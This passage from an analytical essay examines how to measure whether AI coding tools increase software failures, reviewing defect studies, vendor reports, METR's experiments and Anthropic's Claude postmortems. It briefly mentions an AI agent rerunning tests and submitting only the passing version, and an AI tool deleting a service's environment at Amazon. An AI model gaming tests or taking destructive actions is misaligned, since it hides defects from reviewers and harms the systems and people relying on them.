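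Kraishan did compare agents' pull requests with human ones, using a simpler search for suspicious patterns. The search found at least one possible security weakness in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception among the agents at 9.5%, but its pull requests were much larger, so they had many more lines that could contain a weakness.

### Bugs that AI introduces and then fixes

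The census counts only fixes made by humans, so it misses an agent's bugs when people hand them back to the agent to fix. This could matter a great deal, because agents do a lot of fixing. Khosravani and Mockus found words that suggest a bug fix in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects.

In the running example, AI-assisted changes cause 24 of the week's 44 failures. Suppose AI agents repair 16 of those 24 and 5 of the other 20. Humans repair the rest, which are 8 failures caused by AI-assisted changes and 15 caused by other changes. AI-assisted changes then account for 35% of the 23 human fixes but half of all changes. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio of 0.70, so AI-assisted changes would look safer than other changes, although they fail a fifth more often.

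In the extreme case, no human fixes anything. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studied a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote entirely, including its tests, over several weeks. The census would count no AI-introduced bugs in this program, however many it contained.

Leith's records of the conversations with Claude also show errors that never reached a commit. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, its own tests later caught an error in the code. No study based on commits can detect these near misses. The 14.3% comes from one person's work on one project, so it is weak evidence of the normal rate.

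### The wait for a bug to appear

As on a weekly chart, recent changes look safer than they are because their bugs can take months to surface. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of pull requests where the second fixed a defect introduced by the first. The median gap was 88 days, the mean was 158 and the longest was 1,215. In one pair, a contributor changed how Pytest, a testing tool, recognises a self-contained Python installation. The change passed review, but one popular kind of installation lacked the file that the new code looked for. By day 23, users were reporting that Pytest was running test files it should have ignored, and the fix came on day 25.

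Many failures surface in less than 88 days. The researchers left out changes that somebody simply reverted, so their data would miss many of the failures that people notice within hours. They also kept only pairs in which the later pull request included tests. The 88-day figure therefore describes defects that had got past tests and reviewers, like the one that lay dormant at Microsoft from July to November.

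The age of a change strongly affects how many defects of this kind have been found in it. If half of them surface within 88 days, and half of the remainder in each 88 days after that, about 21% will have appeared after 30 days and about 91% after 300. At that rate, if a company's AI-assisted changes are 30 days old on average and its other changes 300, the AI-assisted changes will seem to have less than a quarter as many defects, even if the two are equally good. The census doesn't adjust for age, and most AI commits are recent.

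The other studies account better for the age of each change. Kraishan gives every change the same 90 days, which is fair to both groups but would miss nearly half of the defects in a collection like Patel's. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compare agents and humans within the same quarter of each project. Their finding that agents introduced fewer bugs in later quarters is less secure. They suggest better models and more experienced reviewers as explanations, but there was also less time to find bugs in the later pull requests before data collection ended in November 2025.

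Patel and colleagues also gave the original tasks to eleven AI models, without mentioning the later defect. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When the researchers described the defect, the average success rate was 91.2%. The programmers who made the original changes had all missed the defects too, so these results aren't evidence that AI is worse than people. They do show that AI agents often leave the same gaps as human programmers, which is one reason their failures look ordinary.

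### Easier tasks and different software

Agents may also have a good record because people give them safer work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that documentation, testing and updates to external software packages were among the agents' most common tasks. They drew their human sample from the same projects and periods but did not match it by type of task.

A modest difference in tasks can reverse a comparison of failure rates. Suppose 30% of a company's AI-assisted changes only edit documentation and never fail, compared with 10% of its other changes. Of the remaining changes, 2.4% fail with AI and 2.0% without. Overall, 1.7% of AI-assisted changes fail, compared with 1.8% of the others. In a company that uses agents mainly for difficult repairs, the bias could instead make AI look worse than it is.

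It is also unclear how far this applies inside companies. The studies cover public projects, and three of the four that compare agents or look for faults in agents' code include only projects with more than about 100 stars. The maintainers of such projects can easily refuse a stranger's pull request, whereas a company's reviewers may have a deadline and a colleague waiting. Many company failures also have no bug-fixing commit to trace. When Kiro deleted a service's environment at Amazon, restoring the service may not have required a code change, so SZZ may have had no commit to start from.

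A company has better data than these researchers had. It can start from its incident records instead of searching commit messages for the word "fix". Those records also include failures that engineers repaired by restarting a server or undoing a setting. For failures that do lead to a code fix, a tool like AgentSZZ could suggest the cause of all 44 a week for less than 50 cents, and engineers could check a sample. As with incident reviews, the company should hide the AI labels from both the tool and the engineers until the cause has been decided.

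## Separating the effect of AI from other causes

Studies that trace defects to their source mostly find AI's code changes about as safe as human ones. Yet a firm that monitors software teams reports that incidents rise steeply as teams use more AI. One reason for the mismatch is that companies usually change other things when they adopt AI. To measure how much of a rise AI caused, a company has to estimate how many failures it would have had over the same period without AI.

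### Rival explanations

Suppose failures at the company in the running example rise from 40 to 44 a week in the months after it adopts an AI coding tool. Six other developments could cause the same increase.

| Development | Effect on failures | Could AI have brought it about? |
|---|---|---|
| More changes | Raises the count, but not the rate | Yes |
| Larger changes | Raises failures per change, perhaps not per line | Yes |
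| Overloaded reviewers | Lets more errors through in every kind of change | Yes, though layoffs do it too |
| Harder tasks | Raises the rate | Sometimes, if managers attempt more because they have AI |
| New staff | Raises the rate until they know the systems | Rarely |
| Better incident recording | Raises only the recorded number | Sometimes, if the company buys monitoring tools along with AI |

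Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both AI use and failure. The simplest case is an engineer's experience. New engineers may rely on AI more than their colleagues do, and they also know the company's systems less well. Comparing AI-assisted changes with other changes then partly means comparing new engineers with experienced ones. The usual remedy is to hold the third factor constant, in this case by comparing only changes from engineers with similar experience.

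Adjusting for the third factor hides part of AI's effect when AI causes that factor. If the tool writes long changes, and long changes fail more often, then comparing only changes of equal length would leave out the failures that AI causes by making changes longer. So before adjusting for any factor, the company has to ask whether AI could have altered it. It's usually safe to adjust for a task's difficulty as somebody judged it before the work began, but not for the size of the finished change, because AI could have affected it.

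### Simpson's paradox

Adjusting for risk can reverse a comparison, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose the company sorts ten weeks of changes into high-risk changes, which are any that touch payments or access rights, and the rest.

| | AI-assisted changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 48 failures in 6,000 (0.8%) | 80 failures in 8,000 (1.0%) |
| High-risk | 192 failures in 4,000 (4.8%) | 120 failures in 2,000 (6.0%) |
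| All | 240 failures in 10,000 (2.4%) | 200 failures in 10,000 (2.0%) |

AI-assisted changes fail a fifth less often than other changes in the same risk class. They still fail a fifth more often overall because 40% of them are high-risk, compared with 20% of other changes.

Whether the rows for each class or the total correctly shows AI's effect depends on how the changes ended up in their classes. If managers gave AI more of the high-risk work, engineers doing the same 10,000 changes by hand would have had 300 failures (60 low-risk and 240 high-risk), so AI prevented 60 failures.

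Suppose instead that the same numbers describe small and large changes, and that 2,000 of the AI-assisted changes are large only because the tool wrote more code than the task needed. Without AI, engineers would have made 8,000 small changes and 2,000 large ones, with 200 failures, so AI caused 40 extra. The same table is therefore consistent with 60 fewer failures or 40 more, and we can't determine which is true from the table alone.

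The company can avoid some of this trouble by assigning the risk class when somebody opens the task, before anyone decides whether to use AI. It can still adjust only for the risks it records, so if engineers give AI the tasks they privately expect to be unpleasant, the data won't show it.

### The Faros figure

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports the most alarming company-level figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Faros AI sells software that gathers records from companies' development tools, and it analysed two years of these records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams.

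The ratio divides a team's incidents by its merged pull requests, but it doesn't show that those pull requests caused the incidents. Some may have come from old code, failing hardware or a surge in traffic. Faros AI nevertheless writes that the probability of an incident for each merged pull request has more than tripled. *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, apparently a repost of the company's web version, repeats this claim but adds that the figure is "a ratio, not a probability", because one pull request can be linked to several incidents.

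The headline figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, is also hard to reconcile with the company's other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, so the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, but merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%.

The figures may cover different teams, since not every customer supplies every kind of record. Averaging could also explain the mismatch. Faros AI calculated a percentage change for each team but does not explain how it combined them, and a plain average gives a lot of weight to teams that started with few incidents. If one team goes from 1 incident to 6 and another from 20 to 18, with the same number of pull requests as before, the average change is +245%, but their combined total rises by only 14%, from 21 to 24.

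The next table instead divides the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents by several measures of exposure that Faros AI also reports. The results are only a rough guide because the calculation assumes that all the figures describe the same teams and that the number of developers did not change.

| Incidents per... | Change in exposure | Implied change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Month | None | +58% |
| Deployment | −11.7% | +79% |
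| Merged pull request | +16.2% | +36% |
| Completed task | +33.7% | +18% |
| Changed line of code | +76% | −10% |

The last row combines the extra pull requests with a 51.3% increase in their average size. On these assumptions, the chance of causing an incident fell slightly per line of code but became much higher per deployment. Faros AI acknowledges that it has not yet checked whether the rise persists after adjusting for pull request size.

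Even with a better denominator, the study's design would not separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. Faros AI compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest. This removes stable differences between teams, such as the kind of software they make. But AI use was growing across the industry, so the high-adoption quarters must mostly be the later ones, and any worsening over the two years counts as an effect of AI, whatever caused it. Layoffs, more cyberattacks or a new system for logging incidents could all have contributed. Faros AI describes no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. It also published only the metrics that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, and effects selected this way tend to be exaggerated.

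Faros AI stands to gain from this result, because managers who worry about unmeasured incidents are likely customers. The rise in monthly incidents is still large enough to take seriously, but the 242.7% figure is not a usable estimate of how much AI increases the risk of a change.

### DORA's surveys

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 people about their work and found that AI adoption was still associated with less stable software delivery (Google Cloud, 2025). DORA's explanation is that AI increases the volume of changes, which causes instability where automated testing and other controls are weak.

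DORA measures instability by combining the change failure rate with the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made to deal with a problem in production (RedMonk, 2025). Both are shares of all deployments, so a greater volume of changes can't raise either one by itself. It can raise them only if it also makes each deployment riskier, for instance by giving reviewers less time.

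The survey doesn't show how many extra failures are associated with AI adoption. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the 2025 results are expressed in standard deviations from the mean. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be 0.4 percentage points if companies' change failure rates typically differ from the average by four points, but one point if they differ by ten. Heavy AI users may also work at companies that were already less stable.

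Faros AI dismisses DORA's surveys, arguing that developers feel productive and don't notice the damage downstream, even though those surveys did find more instability. The two disagree more clearly about whether good engineering practices limit the harm. DORA holds that they do, while Faros AI reports that its strongest customers deteriorated as much as the rest. Faros AI's evidence isn't enough to overturn DORA's view, because it has no comparison group and no published results for each kind of company.

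DORA's newer *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) offers a framework for estimating financial returns. It warns companies to expect a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability after adopting AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that the report's sample calculator has the change failure rate rising from 5% to 6%, which adds $344,000 in downtime costs. This one-fifth increase matches the running example, but it is an unmeasured assumption that users are supposed to replace with their own numbers.

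### Averages and extremes at DX

DX, another company that sells measurement tools, finds almost no average effect. *AI's impact on quality*, an issue of its newsletter Engineering Enablement, compares engineers who used AI in the previous 30 days with those who didn't, among about 43,000 engineers at nearly 100 companies. The change failure rate was 0.11% (presumably percentage points) lower for AI users. The difference at individual companies ranged from nearly two points lower with AI to almost three points higher, against an industry benchmark of 4%.

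Some of this range must be due to chance, though the newsletter presents it as proof that AI helps some companies and hurts others. Suppose each company had 1,000 changes from AI users and 1,000 from non-users, all with a true failure rate of 4%. The measured difference would have a standard error of 0.88 percentage points. Among 100 such companies, the best would typically appear about 2.2 points better with AI and the worst about 2.2 points worse, even if AI made no difference at any of them. The newsletter gives neither the number of changes per company nor any confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell how much of the range is real.

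*State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), Justin Reock's DX report for the second quarter of 2026, covers more than 500 organisations. Many of them now have swings of up to three points in either direction, and Reock concludes that AI has amplified the volatility. But the largest swings also tend to be larger in a bigger sample. On the assumptions above, going from 100 companies to 500 would increase the typical extremes from 2.2 points to 2.7, even if nothing changed at any company.

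Reock also explains that DX has stopped comparing AI users with non-users because adoption is above 90%. Very few non-users are left to form a control group, and they are probably unusual. To measure AI's effect, a company must now compare periods, compare teams that adopt at different times, or run an experiment.

### Following the trend through adoption

A simple comparison of failure rates before and after adoption ignores any trend that was already under way. Suppose the company's rate climbed from 1.8% to 2.0% in the 25 weeks before it adopted AI, for an average of 1.9%, and then averaged 2.2% in the next 25 weeks. The apparent effect is 0.3 percentage points. But if the old trend had continued, the rate would have risen from 2.0% to 2.2% and averaged 2.1% without AI, which leaves only 0.1 points to attribute to AI.

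An interrupted time series analysis does this calculation formally. It fits one line to the measurements before adoption and another to those afterwards, then estimates the jump at adoption and the change in slope. The slope matters because some harm could grow slowly as confusing code accumulates. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without AI and that nothing else changed at the same time. Amazon's recent layoffs would violate the second assumption for any AI tool the company introduced around then.

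In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to open-source projects. They found projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI coding assistants in the public repository, and treated the date of the first saved conversation as the date of adoption. In 608 projects, that date fell after the project had appeared on GitHub, so there was an earlier history to compare against.

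After adoption, average monthly commits fell from 19.2 to 7.7. Fang and colleagues think this fall is the main reason the average share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9%, which could otherwise suggest a serious decline in quality. The interrupted time series showed an immediate 13.3% rise in the number of bug-fixing commits, but this was not statistically significant, and the number then gradually fell. Automated builds and tests failed about as often as before (27.4% of the time, compared with 29.1%).

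The paper concludes that there was no broad deterioration in quality, and it claims only an association. This conclusion is slightly too favorable to AI. A 13% rise is larger than the 10% overall rise that the company in the running example is trying to detect, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule it out. The share of fixes is also a kind of rate. If a project produces far less new work but needs nearly as many fixes, the new work could be worse, or people could be repairing old code in a project that has slowed down.

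The analysis lacks a comparison group. About 90% of the projects in the wider sample dated from 2025 or later, and most were small or had one maintainer. Many projects like that begin with a burst of work and then slow down, with or without AI. The model adjusts for each project's age, but it can't show what similar projects without AI did in the same months.

### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

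Difference-in-differences adds the comparison group. Suppose half the company's teams adopt AI in January and their failure rate rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. Over the same months, the other teams' rate rises from 1.8% to 2.1%, perhaps because of a difficult migration that affects everyone. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves 0.2 points as the estimated effect of AI. The two groups needn't start with the same failure rate.

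They do need parallel trends, meaning that the adopting teams' rate would have risen by the same 0.3 points without AI. No one can observe that, but analysts can check whether the groups' rates moved together before adoption. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but the check can't detect another cause that began in January and affected only the adopters.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study the AI code editor Cursor. The study compared 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that never added one, matched on programming language, age and recent activity.

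The projects adopted Cursor in different months, so each adopter could also serve as a comparison for earlier ones until it adopted Cursor itself. Older versions of the method keep using projects as comparisons after they adopt, which gives wrong answers if the tool's effect grows with time. He and colleagues avoided this by fitting their model only to data from months in which a project had not adopted Cursor. The model gave each project its own baseline level and each calendar month its own adjustment. They used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, then subtracted the prediction from what happened.

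| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30.3% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month as they otherwise would have, but this gain in speed disappeared after two months. The extra warnings and complexity persisted.

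Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. In a second model that allowed for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still 9% higher. The two results measure different things. The 30.3% is the estimated total effect of adopting Cursor, including the effect of the extra code. The second model compares warnings in Cursor projects with warnings in projects that have a similar amount of code and similar recent activity.

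The projects passed the test for parallel trends before adoption. The effects on quality were also stronger where the people who had edited Cursor's configuration made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was responsible. However, some teams may have adopted Cursor because they were about to build something big. The code and its warnings would then have appeared even without Cursor. The earlier trends would still look normal, because these teams would have started the work and adopted Cursor at the same time.

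The comparison projects could also have been using AI tools, and nearly half of the adopters (382) showed signs of AI tools other than Cursor. The study therefore measures what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time, rather than the effect of AI compared with none. Fang and colleagues cite a follow-up study of autonomous agents, by Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, that also found lasting increases in warnings and complexity. Neither result shows that more software broke in use, since warnings are not failures.

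### When developers refuse the control group

Random assignment would remove the bias that comes from who adopts AI and why. If a coin toss decides which tasks may involve AI, difficult tasks and new staff are split roughly equally between the two groups. The design still depends on people following the assignment and on having results for every assigned task, including abandoned ones. It also assumes that using AI on one task doesn't affect the others.

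METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. It let experienced open-source developers choose their own tasks and randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, it had concluded that the second experiment's results were unreliable (METR, 2026).

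The main reason was that fewer developers would agree to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

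In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first experiment (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the data are those that AI helps most.

Both experiments measured time, not failures. It is harder to guess which way the same problem would bias a failure rate, because the tasks that developers held back might be tedious ones that AI does safely or sprawling ones where it breaks things. A company interested in failures could consider each of the six ways METR lists to continue its research.

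| Design | Use for measuring failures |
|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer refusals, but too few changes to count rare failures |
| Observational data, such as commits and transcripts | Plenty of changes, but confounding remains |
| Questionnaires | Can pick up unrecorded problems, but people judge poorly how they would have done without AI |
| Fixed tasks, done with or without AI | Nobody can hold back tasks, and researchers can test for known faults, but nothing runs in real use |
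| Evaluations of AI agents working alone | Cheap to repeat, but they leave out the engineers and reviewers |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Nobody can hold back single tasks, but more people may refuse, and the power is lower |

### What a company can still randomise

Unlike METR, a company decides when its teams get new tools. If it plans to give everyone a more autonomous agent, it can randomly choose which teams get it first. Nobody has to give up the AI they already use, and every team eventually gets the new version. The experiment measures the effect of the new agent compared with the old tools rather than with no AI, but few companies are still deciding whether to use AI.

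The number of teams limits what such a rollout can detect. Suppose the company has 40 teams, gives the agent to 20 chosen at random, and compares the two halves. If the teams' true failure rates already differ, typically between 1.5% and 2.5%, chance can put more of the teams with high failure rates in one half. The company would then have only about a 70% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.4%, however long it waited.

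The company does better to combine the lottery with difference-in-differences, comparing each team with its own past so that stable differences between teams cancel out. With 1,000 changes a week in each half, and failures otherwise independent, it would need about 40 weeks of records from before the rollout and 40 from after it to reach the usual 80% power. The earlier records may already exist, but few companies would hold back a new agent from half their teams for 40 weeks. In practice, a staggered rollout is therefore better suited to catching large increases.

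### Why the studies disagree

The defect-tracing studies and the company-level reports measure different things. In the invented example below, AI adoption lets a company make a third more changes with the same number of reviewers. The reviewers have less time for each change, so they miss more errors, whoever made the change.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes a week | 0 | 1,000 |
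| Other changes a week | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate of AI-assisted changes | – | 2.3% |
| Failure rate of other changes | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Failures a week | 30 | 48 |

Three findings about this company are all correct, though they suggest different effects of AI. After adoption, AI-assisted changes are slightly safer than the others. The failure rate across all changes rose by a fifth, from 2.0% to 2.4%, and the number of failures rose by 60%. Of the 18 extra failures a week, 10 come from making 500 more changes at the old rate, and 8 come from the higher rate.

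Comparing AI-assisted changes with other changes made at the same time can't detect the harm from overloaded review, because it affects both kinds of change. The comparison is still useful for deciding whether to give AI a particular task, but it doesn't show whether adopting AI has made the company's software less reliable.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers are under strain. Faros AI reports that the median time a pull request spends in review rose by 441.5% as AI adoption grew, and that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review. If the second figure is a count, part of the increase comes from there being more pull requests overall, and the unreviewed share rose by only about 13%. Reock reports that developers' ratings of review turnaround declined. Faros AI maintains that the problem is how AI writes code, not how people review it, but its data can't separate the two causes.

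To test whether overloaded reviewers are contributing to failures, a company could first check whether changes made without AI have failed more often since the company adopted AI, especially in weeks when reviewers had long queues. An increase would be suggestive at best, because the work that people still do by hand may be the hardest. A firmer test, which doesn't require anyone to stop using AI, is to pick some teams at random and limit how many reviews each person handles at once. If failures per change then fall for both AI-assisted and other work, overloaded review was part of the cause.

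## The records an AI deployment would need

Every method described so far depends on records that many organisations don't keep. A software company usually has much of the information, but its code host, deployment tool and incident tracker may not share an identifier.

### One record for every change

The company in the running example needs a short record for each of its 2,000 weekly changes, including the large majority that never fail. The table shows the record for an invented change to the payments system.

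| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Pull request 48213 | Connects the change to its release and to any incident |
| Time | Opened March 2, merged March 3 | Places the change in the right week |
| AI system and version | Coding agent 2.1, its model, effort set to "high" | Helps to tell whether failures began with an update |
| Degree of assistance | Draft | Separates AI-assisted changes from others |
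| Task type | New feature | Keeps repairs from being compared with documentation |
| Size | 140 lines in 4 files | Allows a rate per line as well as per change |
| Prior risk estimate | High (6% chance of failure) | Adjusts for harder work |
| Reviewer and review time | Reviewer 117, 25 minutes | Helps to detect overloaded reviewers |
| Deployment | Release 9071, March 4 | Dates the start of any effect on customers |
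| Outcome | No failure by June 2 | Supplies both failures and successes |

Software can fill in most of these fields, which matters because busy people skip forms. The main exception is the risk estimate, unless the company bases it on the system the task affects. The estimate should stay fixed once set, because after a change fails, people tend to remember that it looked dangerous from the start.

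The recorded outcome includes the date of the last check, even when the change has succeeded so far, so that analysts can compare changes that have had the same amount of time to fail.

Review time is hard to measure because a code host can log when a reviewer received a change and when they approved it, but not how long they spent reading it. The number of changes they approved that day is a workable substitute, since someone who approved 30 can't have spent half an hour on each.

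A hospital could keep a similar record for every prescription or radiology report that an AI system helps draft. The "deployment" would be the moment the text enters the patient's notes.

### From change to deployment to incident

Four systems have to pass the identifier along:

1. The code host gives each pull request a number and lists its commits.
2. The build system stamps each software package with the commit it came from.
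3. The deployment tool logs which package it installed on which servers, and when.
4. The incident tracker records when the failure began, and an engineer later adds the number of the change that caused it.

An analyst can then start from an incident and look up the AI label, reviewer and risk estimate for the change that caused it. This lookup can fail at several points.

| Break | Example | Remedy |
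|---|---|---|
| The identifier disappears | A squash merge replaces the commits that carried it | Attach the record to the pull request |
| The change bypasses Git | An engineer edits a setting on a web page | Log settings, permissions and AI instructions as changes |
| The supplier makes the change | An AI tool updates itself overnight | Log the tool's version and settings every time |
| The fault lies dormant | Microsoft's faulty update did no harm for over three months | Keep the records for years |
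| Nobody finds the cause | Engineers restart a server and close the incident | Record "unknown" and count these incidents too |

Large releases can also hide the difference between AI-assisted and other changes. Suppose the company releases changes in batches of five and, after a failure, records all five as faulty. Its 44 failures a week then produce 220 changes recorded as faulty, 176 of them wrongly. If half of those 176 are AI-assisted, the company records 112 AI-assisted changes and 108 others as faulty. AI-assisted changes then appear only 4% more likely to fail, when the true figure is 20%. The company can avoid this by releasing changes one at a time, or engineers can find the faulty change by undoing the five one at a time.

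### Near misses and random audits

The record should begin when a developer opens a task, because a change that a reviewer rejects never reaches the deployment tool or the incident tracker. Software can automatically log these rejections, along with other near misses such as failed tests and aborted rollouts, in which engineers release a change to a few customers and withdraw it when something goes wrong. For tests, the company should keep the result of the first run, since an agent may run them many times and submit only the version that passes.

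Even with all these records, the company knows only about the failures that somebody noticed. It can estimate the rest by auditing a random sample of the changes that seem to have worked. Suppose it picks 300 AI-assisted changes and 300 others, all released three months earlier with no recorded failure. Reviewers test each change thoroughly without knowing which ones were AI-assisted. They find a hidden failure in six of the AI-assisted changes and three of the others.

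| | AI-assisted | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a week | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded failures | 24 | 20 |
| Changes with no recorded failure | 976 | 980 |
| Hidden failures in the audit | 6 of 300 (2%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Estimated hidden failures a week | 19.5 | 9.8 |
| Estimated total failures a week | 43.5 | 29.8 |
| Share already recorded | 55% | 67% |

These estimates are rough, but if they were exact, AI-assisted changes would fail 46% more often than others, instead of 20%. The 95% confidence interval for hidden failures among AI-assisted changes runs from about 7 to 42 a week, and a split of six to three could easily be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate would take about 2,300 audited changes of each kind. An audit of 600 can show that the company is missing a lot of failures, but not whether it misses more among AI-assisted changes.

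Auditors also miss failures, but if two of them independently check the same 300 changes, the overlap in their findings helps estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose one finds five hidden failures and the other finds four, with three in common, so that together they find six. The second auditor found three of the first one's five, or 60%. If the second auditor catches 60% of all hidden failures, finding four implies a total of 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7. The true number is probably higher, because both auditors are likely to miss subtle defects.

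An audit can also measure how well people catch the AI's errors, but only if the company keeps the AI's original drafts as well as the final versions. In the Kenyan clinics, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations reached the final notes, so clinicians stopped at most 42% of them.

### Report fields for healthcare AI

In September 2026, Sebin and Karaman Sebin proposed a list of fields for reports of healthcare AI incidents. Most of these fields have an equivalent in the software record.

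| Healthcare field | Nearest equivalent for software |
|---|---|
| Product and version | AI system and version |
| Intended use | Task type |
| Clinical setting | The system that the change affects |
| Input state | The files and documents the AI had read |
| Output and its uncertainty | The AI's original draft |
| User response | What the engineer and reviewer did with the draft |
| Downstream action | Deployment |
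| Severity and affected subgroup | Outcome, and which customers it affected |
| Corrective action and recurrence | The incident tracker's later entries |
| Exposure denominator, where definable | The number of records, including successes |

The input state is worth adding to the software record. In the incident that Amazon conceded, the AI tool had relied on an outdated wiki, which a record of the tool's version alone would not have shown.

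The records also need to show how the user responded, because people often follow bad advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an experiment with 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this effect.

Calculating a failure rate requires an exposure denominator, the number of times the tool was used. A nurse reporting a wrong dose can't know that number, so the hospital would do better to take it from the tool's usage logs than from incident reports. The hospital also has to decide what counts as a use. An alert system might produce 10,000 alerts, of which doctors open 4,000 and act on 500. Twenty harmful events would be 0.2% of the alerts produced but 4% of those acted on.

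Version history lets a hospital check whether problems began with an update, but a model can also get worse without one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false alarms increased over time. Nobody has tested their proposed list in practice, and they set no numerical thresholds for action because an acceptable rate depends on the use and the setting.

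### When the AI tool itself gets worse

A company with perfect records of its own work can still have more failures because its AI supplier changed something. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers were getting worse. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had syntax errors. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes these bugs.

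| Bug | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5; fixed September 4 | Affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% at the peak |
| A wrong setting on some servers | August 25 to September 2 | Produced stray characters and broken code |
| A code update exposed a compiler bug | From late August; rolled back September 4–12 | Sometimes dropped the most probable next word |

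The 16% figure is for the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Still, the routing bug sent at least one message to the wrong server for about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). Mixing affected requests with unaffected ones would also have made the decline harder to detect. Suppose a model normally scores 90% on a test of 1,000 questions, and a bug lowers its score to 80% on the requests it affects. If the bug affects 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. If it affects 16%, the score falls by 1.6 points, but chance alone would typically move the score by about 0.9 points on a fresh set of 1,000 questions.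 Comparing the affected servers with the rest would reveal the full ten-point gap, but only someone who already suspected those servers would know to compare them.

User reports were also confusing because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers. The change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

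The compiler bug would have been hard to trace even with good links. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related fault, and the workaround happened to hide the deeper one. The August code update removed it because the update's writers believed they had fixed the cause. Blaming that update would be partly correct, because it exposed a fault that already existed.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests, running them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and building tools to investigate user feedback while preserving privacy. It also added an automatic check for unexpected characters. Mike Hearn, a critic quoted by InfoQ, said the company appeared to have no unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and thought it was relying too heavily on broad evaluations.

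### A second postmortem

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published seven months later in April 2026, traces another wave of complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Faster but less capable answers |
| Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept clearing it on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
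| Told Claude to keep its text short | April 16 to April 20 | Worse coding |

The overlap again made the decline look broad and inconsistent. The first change was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic later judged wrong. The second had a bug that got past human and automated code review, several kinds of testing and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. Anthropic had tested the third for weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation it ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

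The improvements promised in 2025 had not prevented these bugs, although the comparison is a little unfair because the earlier bugs were in the servers and these were in the product built on top of them. This time Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions broadly, gradually roll out changes that might make the model less capable, and have more staff use the public version.

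These cases show that a customer's records need more than the model's name. A record reading "Claude Code, Opus 4.6" would have been the same on March 3 and March 5, although the default effort changed in between. Recording the effort setting and software version would have helped in 2026, but not in 2025, when the faults were on Anthropic's servers. A customer can watch for both kinds of problem by giving the tool the same test tasks every day and charting the results.

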